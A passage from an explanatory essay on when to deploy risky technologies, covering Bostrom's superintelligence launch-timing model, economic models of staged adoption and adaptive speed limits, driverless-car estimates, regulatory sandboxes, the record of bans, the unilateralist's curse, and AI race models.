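Bostrom grants that the best date differs from person to person. Under the basic rule, somebody with a 10% yearly chance of dying should wait only two years when the starting risk is 50% and $k=0.2$. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait. These differences weaken the comparison with surgery, because a heart patient chooses to accept the risk of an operation, whereas a launch would impose the same risk on healthy young people who would do better to wait.

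Some readers who discussed the paper online also objected that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and others doubted that everyone would receive the treatment. Bostrom considers the figure conservative, because it assumes that people would still die of accidents and infections as often as 20-year-olds do now, and it leaves out more exotic ways of surviving. His reasons address the complaint that the number is too high even if everything goes well, but not the doubt about who would benefit. If only a tenth of people got the full 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 176 years, and the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 77%.

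A related objection is that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, and the calculations with lower mortality show how much longer. One reader pointed out that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. He replied, without giving a probability, that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The main results therefore apply to people who expect little from ordinary medicine in the next few decades.

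The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Several readers thought that a badly designed or badly controlled superintelligence might leave people alive in permanent servitude. Anyone who takes this seriously should count such an outcome as more than one death when estimating $p$, which raises $p_0$ and lengthens the wait. Because the model adds up expected years of life, it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die. It would therefore rate killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years as slightly better than doing nothing. Hardly anyone would accept that, which is a good reason not to use expected lifespan as the only measure.

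The main dispute is over whether to count only people who already exist. Critics said this choice decides the answer in advance, because people who will otherwise die within decades have little to lose from a gamble on a much longer life. They added that the model leaves out some of existing people's wishes. Many want humanity to continue after them and their children to grow up in a world they recognise.

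Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the restriction as a complete moral view, but regards it as one component of a more plausible one. He thinks it useful to examine one component at a time, as he did from the opposite side in earlier papers on existential risk. In one of those, from 2003, he showed that even very long delays can be right if they reduce the chance of extinction. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. In the paper, Bostrom suggests that concern for family roughly cancels out, since people care about ageing parents as well as children.

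His description of governments is probably accurate, but it doesn't justify leaving future people out. Somebody can care much less about future generations than about the living and still care whether there are any. Even a modest concern changes the answer, as one reader showed by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. With a starting risk of 50% and $k=0.2$ again, the best launch date for existing people is 7.7 years away and gives them an expected 1,038 years of life. If they accept 10% less, they can wait about 16 years, and the chance that the launch kills everyone falls from 11% to 2%.

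## Learning about risks through limited use

Some technologies become safer only when people use them, whereas the timing models assume that a technology becomes safer while people wait. Engineers can run a driverless car on a test track for years without meeting most of the odd situations that occur on public roads. If a regulator forbids all use until somebody has proved the car safe, engineers may never get the evidence they need to prove it.

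*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a technology. Learning by doing means discovering its effects by using it on a larger scale. Learning by waiting means discovering them over time while the scale stays the same, perhaps because researchers study the technology or a slow side effect appears. Learning by doing may spread a dangerous technology that nobody can recall, while learning by waiting delays the benefits of a good one. Finding some hazards requires both, since a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for a long time.

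### Option value in two years

Suppose that a technology gains 100 a year if it is safe and loses 200 a year if it is harmful, and that there is a 35% chance that it is harmful. On average, a year of full use loses 5:

$$0.65\times 100-0.35\times 200=-5$$

Someone who had to decide today for two years at once would therefore refuse, because the expected result is a loss of 10.

Suppose that a year of full use reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, and that people can then withdraw it. They still expect to lose 5 in the first year. In the second year they keep the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 65 on average, so the two years are worth 60. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Here the ability to withdraw is worth 70, the difference between a gain of 60 with it and a loss of 10 without it.

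If people can't withdraw it, they can still start small. The economist Joshua Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a real harm equals the scale of use, so that use at half scale has a 50% chance of revealing it (Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*). Half-scale use loses 2.5 in the first year. There are then three possibilities for the second year:

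- The technology is safe (65%), and people expand it to full scale and gain 100.
- It is harmful and they have noticed (17.5%), so they stop expanding but remain stuck at half scale and lose 100.
- It is harmful and they have not noticed (17.5%), so they expand it and lose 200.

The second year is worth 12.5 on average, and the two years together are worth 10. The table compares this policy with the others. The last row shows the case where a year of study without any use also has a 50% chance of revealing the harm.

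| First year | Total if people can withdraw it | Total if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No use, and none later | 0 | 0 |
| Full use | 60 | −10 |
| Half-scale use | 27.5 | 10 |
| Study without use | 30 | 30 |

Full use is the best policy when people can withdraw the technology and the worst when they cannot. Study is better than a half-scale trial either way, because it provides the same information without the expected loss. The case for limited use therefore depends on how much people could learn without it.

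### Gradual adoption when time brings the knowledge

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a case in which people learn only by waiting. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be heading for a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have already switched can't switch back.

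People become more optimistic with every year that passes without a disaster. Let $\mu$ be the current probability that a disaster will ever come, $\lambda$ the yearly chance of its arrival if it is coming, and $\eta$ the chance that a sector can't switch back. If $L$ is what the sector loses by being stuck, it should adopt the new technology when

$$\text{this year's gain}>\mu\lambda\eta L$$

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, $\mu$ starts at 20%, $\lambda$ is 5% and $\eta$ is 50%, so a sector should adopt the new technology only if its yearly gain is above 0.5% of $L$. In the safest sector, damage would cancel everything the new technology produced. If that sector got stuck, it would lose the future output of the old technology, which is worth about 50 years of present output after discounting, so it should wait for a gain of about 25% of its yearly output. In the riskiest sector,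 the damage is five times as large, and the sector should at first adopt only if the gain is above about 168%.

These requirements fall as people become more optimistic. Without a disaster, $\mu$ drops to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The new technology's advantage over the old one also grows, so switching becomes worthwhile in more sectors, and adoption speeds up after a slow start.

Surprisingly, faster improvement delays full adoption. The paper gives full adoption dates of about 40 and almost 60 years for two rates of improvement, and the same assumptions also give the dates at which the safest sector should start:

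| Extra yearly growth from the new technology | Safest sector adopts | Riskiest sector adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percentage points | Year 18 | Year 43 |
| 1.8 percentage points | Year 9 | Year 59 |

A technology that improves faster soon offers the safest sector a worthwhile gain. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so a sector with high potential damage would lose more if it could not stop using it. Rapid growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters little by comparison. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They should adopt sooner when the technology improves faster.

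The dates deserve little weight because they depend on the new technology starting out no better than the old one, which leaves early adopters almost nothing to gain. If it started 30% better, the safest sector in the slower case would adopt at once and the riskiest about ten years earlier. A more basic problem is that nobody uses the technology for the first 18 years in the original slower case, yet the estimated chance of disaster still falls from 20% to about 9%. This makes sense if researchers can discover misuse without wide adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman think they often can, but much less sense for a harm that only users would reveal.

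The economists also find that companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order, since a use that does great social harm can be profitable. A uniform tax would slow all adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-harm sectors adopt freely while barring the most harmful uses until a set date. This policy resembles sorting a general-purpose technology by use, except that it relaxes the restrictions as evidence accumulates.

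### When use produces the knowledge

Gans wrote partly in reply to an earlier version of that paper. He agrees that people should hold back an irreversible technology while a laboratory evaluates it. But if only real use reveals the harm, nobody learns about it by waiting, and people may have reason to adopt sooner.

When people can reverse adoption, even a pessimist may want full use. Let $b$ be the yearly benefit, $d$ the yearly damage if the technology is harmful, and $\delta$ the weight on the second year. Full use is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below

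$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

(Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake, but this formula follows from its payoffs.) In the two-year example, $b$ is 100, $d$ is 300 and both years count equally, so people should accept up to a 50% chance of harm. If they couldn't learn and withdraw, they should accept no more than 33%.

When adoption is irreversible but use can reveal harm, optimists do better to start smaller, and some pessimists do better to run a trial than to refuse the technology. If the chance of harm in the example were 30%, people who could learn nothing would adopt everywhere, because the average gain would be 10 a year. If they could learn from use, they would do better to start at 58% of full scale and expand later. At 35%, people who could learn nothing would refuse the technology, but a trial at a little under half scale would be worth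 the expected loss. Above a threshold between 37% and 38%, no trial is worthwhile.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when a product behaves in the world much as it does in the test, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it. This is a good argument for real use, but a small trial with a few thousand users can't reproduce the effects of universal use.

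#### How large should a trial be?

In Gans's model, learning increases in proportion to use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that the first users teach the most. If $\kappa$ users would settle the question for certain, a trial with $n$ users settles it with probability $(n/\kappa)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Let $G$ be the value of settling it and $c$ the expected net harm from each extra test user. The best trial has

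$$n^*=\kappa\left(\frac{\alpha G}{c\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

users, up to a maximum of $\kappa$.

For example, suppose that 10,000 users would settle the question and $\alpha$ is one half, so a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of settling it. If the answer is worth a million and each test user causes an expected net harm of 100, the best trial has 2,500 users. If the harm per user doubles, the best trial shrinks to 625 users, with only a 25% chance of settling the question. The model ignores the fixed cost of running a trial, which would make many very small trials pointless.

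An unregulated company would choose a larger trial than is best for society. It ignores most of the harm to other people, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is also more optimistic about the risk. Making the company pay for damage afterwards does not fully solve the problem, because a company that expects no damage doesn't expect to pay anything. A tax in advance could correct for its optimism only if the regulator knew what the company believed, and the company would have a reason to pretend to be more pessimistic to lower the tax.

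Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend regulating in two stages. The regulator first allows full release or limits the product to a trial, and then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. They cite a restricted release of an AI model in April 2026 as evidence that companies will sometimes limit use voluntarily to learn about risks.

They find that if nobody can reverse the first release, the regulator should either allow or forbid it. But they model irreversibility by giving no weight to the second period, so information has no value by assumption. In the two-year example, a half-scale trial had value even though nobody could reverse it, because people could still decide not to expand it.

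### Technology speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. A larger scale increases society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if the technology is bad. The company learns which is true as the scale grows and as time passes. The regulator learns too, but the company always knows at least as much.

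The company is also more willing to take risks than society is. It may keep a disproportionate share of the gains or escape part of the losses. The regulator doesn't know how strong this bias is or what private information the company has. It can tax, subsidise or limit the technology.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the company can scale up by each date, and the regulator changes future caps as it learns. The company pays nothing extra below the cap. A regulator might allow a manufacturer to sell 20 benchtop DNA printers in the first year, then raise the cap to 100 for the second year if the printers' screening software catches every disguised pathogen sequence that testers submit, and keep it at 20 otherwise. To set the caps, the regulator works out how it would scale up the technology over time if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

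The first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better expected result in its worst case. A policy's worst case is the combination of private information and bias, among all those the company might have, that leaves society worst off under that policy.

The regulator makes no use of what the company knows, but the company can still act on bad news by staying below the cap. Because the company is more willing to gamble than society is, any evidence that makes it hold back would also make society want it to hold back. If the manufacturer discovers a flaw in its screening and stays at 20 machines, society does at least as well as it would have with 100.

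The second theorem shows that if the technology can be used at only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later, whatever happens. Other policies may give the same guarantee at the start. For example, a regulator could use the same caps but pay the company to scale right up to them. The payment might persuade the company to ignore its own bad news, so the regulator would later want to stop paying. A policy that the regulator has no reason to abandon is valuable because companies that expect a regulator to change its mind may adjust their behaviour to influence it.

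In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the same economists had proposed adaptive quotas for a case where waiting provides no new information. Once time is included, the speed of expansion matters as well as the final scale.

#### A safeguard that matures during the wait

In the model so far, waiting only reveals whether the technology is good or bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model by letting a bad technology become good, which could happen if people invent a safeguard or pass effective laws. They assume this is less likely in any given period when the technology is already widespread, because large-scale harm is harder to mitigate. An adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee, but the regulator must recalculate the caps.

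Suppose developers have a 20% chance each year of perfecting the DNA printer's screening while only 20 machines are in use. With thousands of machines of many makes in use, the chance might be 5%. The average wait for good screening would then be 20 years instead of five, and far more machines would be unscreened in the meantime. This is another reason to keep a safeguard-first technology small at the start. But some safeguards develop faster with wider use, because more users report faults or more customers pay for improvements. A tight cap could delay those safeguards.

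The guarantee also holds only if the regulator can count the units in use and enforce the cap. A company could get around a cap on the number of machines by building larger ones. The theorems don't give the right caps for any real technology, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should choose them.

### Driverless cars

The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying a technology that improves with use concerns driverless cars. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modeled 500 possible futures, with different assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them.

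Two of the scenarios show why waiting can be costly:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. In the full report, *The Enemy of Good*, waiting did not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions that Kalra and Groves tried. At best, it led to about the same number.

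Learning seems to explain only part of the difference between these scenarios, although RAND emphasises that cars improve by driving more miles. Under late release, the cars go on sale 20 years later but become nearly perfect at most five years later. Most of the loss probably comes from people driving themselves during those 20 years.

The early cars are also safer than human drivers from the first day, so the policy never increases total deaths for the sake of learning. A harder case would be a car that started out 10% more deadly than human drivers. With about 37,000 American road deaths a year, replacing 1% of driving with such cars would cause about 37 extra deaths a year. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would save more than 26,000 lives a year. Reaching that point even a day sooner would save more lives than a year of the early trial would take. A small early release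 is better by this count, but the people killed in the trial would not be the people saved later, and many of them would be pedestrians or other drivers who never agreed to take part.

The forecast also depends on the public tolerating early crashes. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry. She thought the best policy was probably somewhere between releasing cars that are slightly better than average and waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a robotics company working on driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the study.

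#### The forecast and the record

Neither scenario has happened. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, but companies began running driverless taxis in parts of a few American cities, where they could monitor every vehicle and withdraw the whole fleet if necessary. In 2025, Waymo, the largest American operator, reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. If that is right, its cars easily passed the 10% threshold for injuries. But the comparison was made by Waymo and covers only the places it chose to serve.

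Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. Americans have roughly 1.2 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles they drive. A fleet would have to drive about 260 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was below the human average. If its death rate were only 10% lower, showing the difference would take tens of billions of miles. Nobody could have verified RAND's 10% threshold for deaths before the cars were in wide use, a problem Kalra herself raised.

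Driverless cars have faced a limited backlash. In October 2023, a driverless car run by the company Cruise hit and dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its driverless taxis in 2024. Other companies continued, partly because regulators could treat one company's fleet separately from the rest. The record so far therefore supports early release under close supervision more than immediate sale to the public.

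### The case for deploying first

Ordinary cars are the standard example of a technology that became safe after deployment. In the early 1920s, the United States had about 24 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven, roughly 20 times today's rate. Engineers added better brakes, seat belts, crumple zones and airbags. Governments built divided highways, licensed drivers and campaigned against drunk driving. Much of this came from studying crashes, and nobody in 1900 could have designed the whole system.

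Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, sees safety as part of that progress. Examples include pressure valves on steam engines, guards on machine tools and antiseptics in surgery. In his view, halting progress wouldn't necessarily make the world safer, because people would still be exposed to disease, famine and the faults of existing machines. He opposes slowing research in general and thinks any ban should be narrow or temporary.

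His position is closer to staged release than to either releasing everything to see what happens or holding a technology back until every safeguard exists. He thinks the old pattern of waiting for deaths and then investigating them should be improved on, especially as technologies become more powerful. He also approves of developing some safeguards first, as the scientists at Asilomar did.

The history of cars is also a weaker argument for deploying first than it appears. Some of the delay in making cars safer came after the safeguards were known. Aircraft had seat belts decades before the American government required them in new cars in 1968. Wide use revealed the problem, but manufacturers and governments still had to act on it, and millions of people died on the roads over the century. Using seat belts earlier would have saved many of them without much slowing the spread of cars.

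### When early failures are too large

Like the proactionary default, learning from failure works only while early failures are small and reversible. A small release doesn't guarantee this when a disaster would be just as large with few users as with many. Selling ten benchtop DNA printers instead of 1,000 makes it less likely that a malicious buyer gets one, but a pathogen made on one of the ten would spread just as far. For such hazards, people should learn from laboratory tests, simulated attacks and weaker versions of the technology. Advocates of learning by doing accept part of this argument. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

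Limited use can also fail to reveal rare harms. Suppose a product seriously injures one user in 10,000 each year. A one-year trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of finding no injuries. If 10 million people then use the product, it will injure about 1,000 of them a year. Slow harms can escape notice too, because a successful one-year trial provides almost no evidence about whether the product causes a disease that takes 20 years to develop.

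### Designing a staged release

A staged release is useful only if people can learn something at each stage and act on it before the next. Such a trial under official supervision is often called a *regulatory sandbox*. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the EU's AI Act defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework set up by a competent authority. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have adopted the idea for financial products since Britain's financial regulator introduced it in 2015.

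#### Size

The smallest useful trial depends on how rare the harm is. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case within a year, organisers need about three divided by the yearly rate:

| Yearly rate of harm per user | Users needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

If the harm occurs at the stated rate, each of these trials injures about three people on average. The organisers can therefore ask whether the knowledge would justify three cases of the harm. It might justify three broken wrists if the participants had agreed to the risk, but it would not justify three releases of a dangerous pathogen, so no size of trial would be suitable for that risk.

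#### Users

The choice of users determines what the organisers can learn. Careful experts are less likely to hurt themselves, but the organisers learn little from them about how ordinary customers will use the product. Reputable laboratories could show whether a DNA printer is reliable, but not whether a criminal could defeat its screening. To test the screening, the organisers need to pay people to attack the system under supervision, which is known as red-teaming.

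Consent from users is not enough if the harm falls on others. Pedestrians share the risk of a driverless car trial, so the authorities who represent them should have a say in where it takes place. It also makes sense to begin with uses that would do little damage if they went wrong, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend for whole sectors.

#### Measurements

Serious harm may be too rare to measure directly, so organisers often need to count more common events that tend to precede it. For driverless cars, these include minor collisions, hard braking and occasions when a remote operator had to help. Organisers should check that these events predict serious harm, because a company can reduce hard braking without reducing deaths. They also need figures for whatever the technology would replace, because nobody can tell whether ten collisions is a good result without knowing the crash rate of human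 drivers on the same streets.

People may hide failures if they are punished for reporting them. American aviation regulators accept confidential reports of safety incidents and treat the people who submit them more leniently, which helps the regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes. Someone other than the developer should also see the raw data, since the developer usually gains from wider use of the technology.

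#### Halting

The organisers should decide what will stop the trial before it starts, when nobody has yet seen results that they would like to explain away. Suppose that 3,000 people use a product for a year and that an acceptable product would injure three of them on average. A dangerous version would injure nine. The number of injuries will vary by chance, so any threshold will sometimes give the wrong answer:

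| Halt after | Chance of halting the acceptable product | Chance of halting the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 injuries | 18% | 95% |
| 7 injuries | 3% | 79% |

A false alarm delays the product while investigators look for the cause, but missing a real danger allows the product to spread. If people could not withdraw it later, five cases would usually be the better threshold. A single case should be enough when it reveals a way to cause a disaster.

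The organisers also need to be able to carry out the halt, so they should know where every unit is, keep the old method available and rehearse the withdrawal. Gans adds that funders should support several designs of a new technology, so that there is an alternative if the leading one proves harmful. Between stages, the safest default is to pause deployment until a named body has reviewed the results and approved the next stage. If the next stage begins automatically, it will go ahead even when the results haven't been reported.

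## Whether a delay or a ban can hold

A halt protects people only if everyone who could deploy the technology observes it. A company that stops selling benchtop DNA printers until screening improves achieves little if a competitor sells unscreened ones in the meantime. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore has to judge whether it would last.

### The record of bans

In October 1995 governments agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, and it came into force in 1998. The Red Cross said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had banned a weapon before it was used in battle. Sandberg reports that states have largely supported the protocol and show little interest in such weapons, although some developers may have partly circumvented it by making lasers that dazzle people. A 1977 convention against military weather modification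 has also held. The United States had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War, but the method was unreliable, and no army has found a useful one since. Hardly anyone wanted the reproductive cloning of humans, and most countries condemned or banned it after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep.

Other bans failed. In the 1990s the US government used export controls to try to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but people could copy code and send it over the internet. Decades of global effort against recreational drugs have not stopped people from making and using them widely.

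Sandberg concludes from a longer list of cases that a ban can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, if few people want it, or if one body can decide and enforce the rule. The table applies these conditions to seven cases, and some entries are judgement calls.

| Technology | Hard to hide | Weak demand | One point of control | Did restraint hold? |
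|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Yes, in use | Yes | No | Largely |
| Military weather modification | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human reproductive cloning | No | Yes | No | Largely |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Online gambling in the US | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Strong encryption | No | No | No | No |
| Recreational drugs | No | No | No | No |

Nuclear weapons and online gambling are the most informative cases because demand for both was widespread. Governments could not keep the principles of the bomb secret, but they could restrict materials and key components, and they put political pressure on states that sought the weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. A 2006 law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Determined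 gamblers could get around the law, but it held back a market aimed at Americans until states began to legalise online betting.

#### What these cases cannot prove

Seven cases can suggest explanations but can't show how often bans work. Sandberg chose well-known examples and drew his conditions from them, so the same examples can't also test the conditions. Someone testing the conditions would have to apply them to other bans, preferably before knowing how those bans turned out.

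It is also hard to tell what a ban contributed. If nobody wanted to clone people, there might be no cloned people today even without a law. The weather convention may have restrained nobody, because the technology never worked well. These cases are therefore weak evidence that a treaty can hold back a technology that armies or companies badly want.

The record also makes delay look less promising than it is, because most bans are judged by whether they lasted. A delay has to last only until the safeguard is ready. Sandberg finds that none of the bans was fully effective, which fits the technology completion conjecture, but an imperfect ban can still delay a technology by several useful years.

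#### Whom a ban stops

Researchers and companies obey bans more readily than criminals do. Drug laws drastically reduced scientific research on the use of banned drugs, while illegal producers developed new drugs and new ways of making fentanyl. American secrecy orders on patents also reduced later invention and commercial use, even after the government lifted the orders.

A delay to wait for safeguards could fail even if nobody openly defied it, because a ban on all work with a hazardous technology may stop the researchers who would have built the safeguard and leave less careful people to continue. The export controls on encryption did something similar by restricting a technology that is itself a safeguard. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use weak encryption that companies had designed to satisfy the old export rules.

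### When one actor is enough

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but one person was enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the curse.

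If ten independent actors each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful project good, the chance that at least one proceeds is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

The 10% depends on how harmful the project is compared with people's uncertainty about it. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate of the project's value is wrong by a random amount. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each actor has a 16% chance of judging the project good, and the chance that at least one of four actors proceeds is about 50%. If the harm is twice as large, each actor's chance falls to 2.3%, and the chance that at least one of ten proceeds is only 21%. Well-meaning people are therefore unlikely to go ahead with something plainly terrible, but much more likely to go ahead with a new technology whose harm might be enormous if their uncertainty about it is just as large.

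The arithmetic favours safeguards. If ten funders each have a 50% chance of overlooking a good one, at least one will fund it 99.9% of the time:

$$1-0.5^{10}\approx 99.9\%$$

One funder can get a safeguard developed, but the safeguard also has to be in place everywhere the hazard exists. For example, one sponsor is enough to develop screening software for DNA printers, but every manufacturer has to install it.

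#### If the actors make the same mistakes

Both figures assume that the actors err independently, but actors often read the same papers and consult the same experts. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the harmful project would go ahead 10% of the time and the good safeguard would get funding only 50% of the time.

Even a modest correlation among judges' votes makes a unanimous mistake much more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 judges who are each right 70% of the time.

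 If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, the simulated judges are all wrong about once in 2,000. The table applies the same method to the two examples here:

| Correlation between errors | Harmful project goes ahead | Good safeguard gets funding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 91% |
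| 1 | 10% | 50% |

Correlation between funders' judgments therefore reduces the danger from independent action, but it also weakens the protection of having many funders. At a correlation of 0.5, all ten are about 90 times as likely to overlook the safeguard as they would be if they judged independently. To avoid this, funders need to differ in how they choose projects, because adding more funders who think alike helps much less.

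#### Agreements that one party can spoil

A single actor can also block something good. If ten states must all ratify a worthwhile treaty and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 65% of the time. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nearly thirty years later it still had not. Even so, only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025. A delay is more likely to begin if it can take effect among the states or companies that matter most without waiting for everyone else.

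#### Reasons to doubt the curse

The 65% figure also depends on people acting on their own impressions without asking why nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that sensible people would ask. Suppose 15 scientists are deciding separately whether to publish a result that is equally likely to be helpful or dangerous. Each judges correctly 75% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. One scientist's decision matters only if the other 14 stay silent, and their silence is evidence that the result is dangerous.

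If every scientist acts on their own impression of a result, somebody publishes a dangerous one 99% of the time. If they all consider what the others' silence implies, each publishes only about 15% of the time when a result seems helpful. This lowers the chance that somebody publishes a dangerous result to 43%, but the group then suppresses a helpful result 18% of the time. With a majority vote, which pools their judgements, the group would make either mistake less than 2% of the time.

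Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such situations become less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not clearly support this principle, as its proposers concede. Some valuable discoveries began with a person who ignored the majority, and a general rule of conformity would have prevented some of them. Such cases are a good reason to limit the principle to irreversible actions.

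### When rivals race

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone wants the same outcome. Rivals, however, may knowingly deploy a dangerous technology because they fear losing to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing for a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology that it knows how to build. A more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of disaster for both sides. A state with more knowledge can deploy the same version more safely, and at the top level no risk remains. Waiting to reach that level is equivalent to waiting for a safeguard.

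The winner gets a payoff of 0, and a disaster gives both states a payoff of $-1$. The loser gets $-e$, where $e$ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents enmity, so even bitter enemies would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

#### When a state stops waiting

Suppose that both states are at the middle level. If they wait, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting costs each an expected $e/2$. Let $h$ be the chance that deploying the basic version ends the race immediately, and let $d$ be the chance that it does so through disaster. A state that deploys avoids the expected loss of $e/2$ with probability $h$, but suffers a loss of 1 with probability $d$. It should therefore deploy if

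$$\frac{eh}{2}>d$$

A laggard that is almost certain to lose has more to gain from a gamble. If it waits, it loses nearly all of $e$, so it deploys if $eh>d$. But its $d$ is larger, because it understands the technology less well.

In one of the paper's examples, $d$ is 11% for a state deploying the most powerful version it can build and 1% for a state deploying one level below that. With $h$ set at 14%, the model gives these overall chances that the race ends in disaster:

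| Enmity | What the laggard does | One state behind | States tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Deploys at once | 41% | 7% |

At low enmity, nobody deploys until the technology is safe. At moderate enmity, the laggard waits because it would run an 11% risk for a small chance of winning. If it catches up, it can deploy at a 1% risk, so it joins in and the shared risk rises. The rise is tiny here because the leader alone would have run nearly the same risk.

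At high enmity, the laggard deploys while it is still behind. Catching up would let it make the same attempt much more safely, which would sharply reduce the shared risk. But the laggard must be capable enough to have a real chance of winning. If $h$ were 12%, deploying would give it only a 1% chance of winning, and even an enmity of 0.9 would not justify an 11% risk.

This complicates the usual advice to slow a rival down. Export controls might keep a rival too far behind to compete, or leave it just capable and desperate enough to gamble. In Stafford and colleagues' model, lower enmity never raises the risk, and they suggest that building trust may be a better policy than managing the gap between rivals.

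#### Safety research that backfires

Making a technology safer can increase the overall risk if it persuades states to stop waiting. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is behind. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a 21% risk, both states wait while the gap lasts, and the overall chance of disaster is about 4%. If research cuts the risk to 16%, both states deploy at once, and the overall chance rises to about 17%. Binder's safety technique could do harm in a similar way, by persuading a threatened government to launch too early.

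Safety research can still be worthwhile. When states are very hostile to each other, they may already be deploying their most powerful versions of the technology, in which case any safety improvement reduces the danger. When rivals are still holding back, it may be better to share a safety technique once it removes most of the risk than to release a series of small improvements.

#### How far to trust the model

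When several outcomes are possible, Stafford and colleagues use the one with the lowest risk, so real states might end up with a riskier one. Their model also leaves out the cost of research and the chance that a laggard gives up. The model is better for identifying dangerous situations than for estimating a probability.

One of its predictions has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. Participants also responded to their opponents' latest moves. We can't infer from a laboratory game how a government would behave with millions of lives at stake, but the experiment suggests that the prediction doesn't depend on perfectly rational players.

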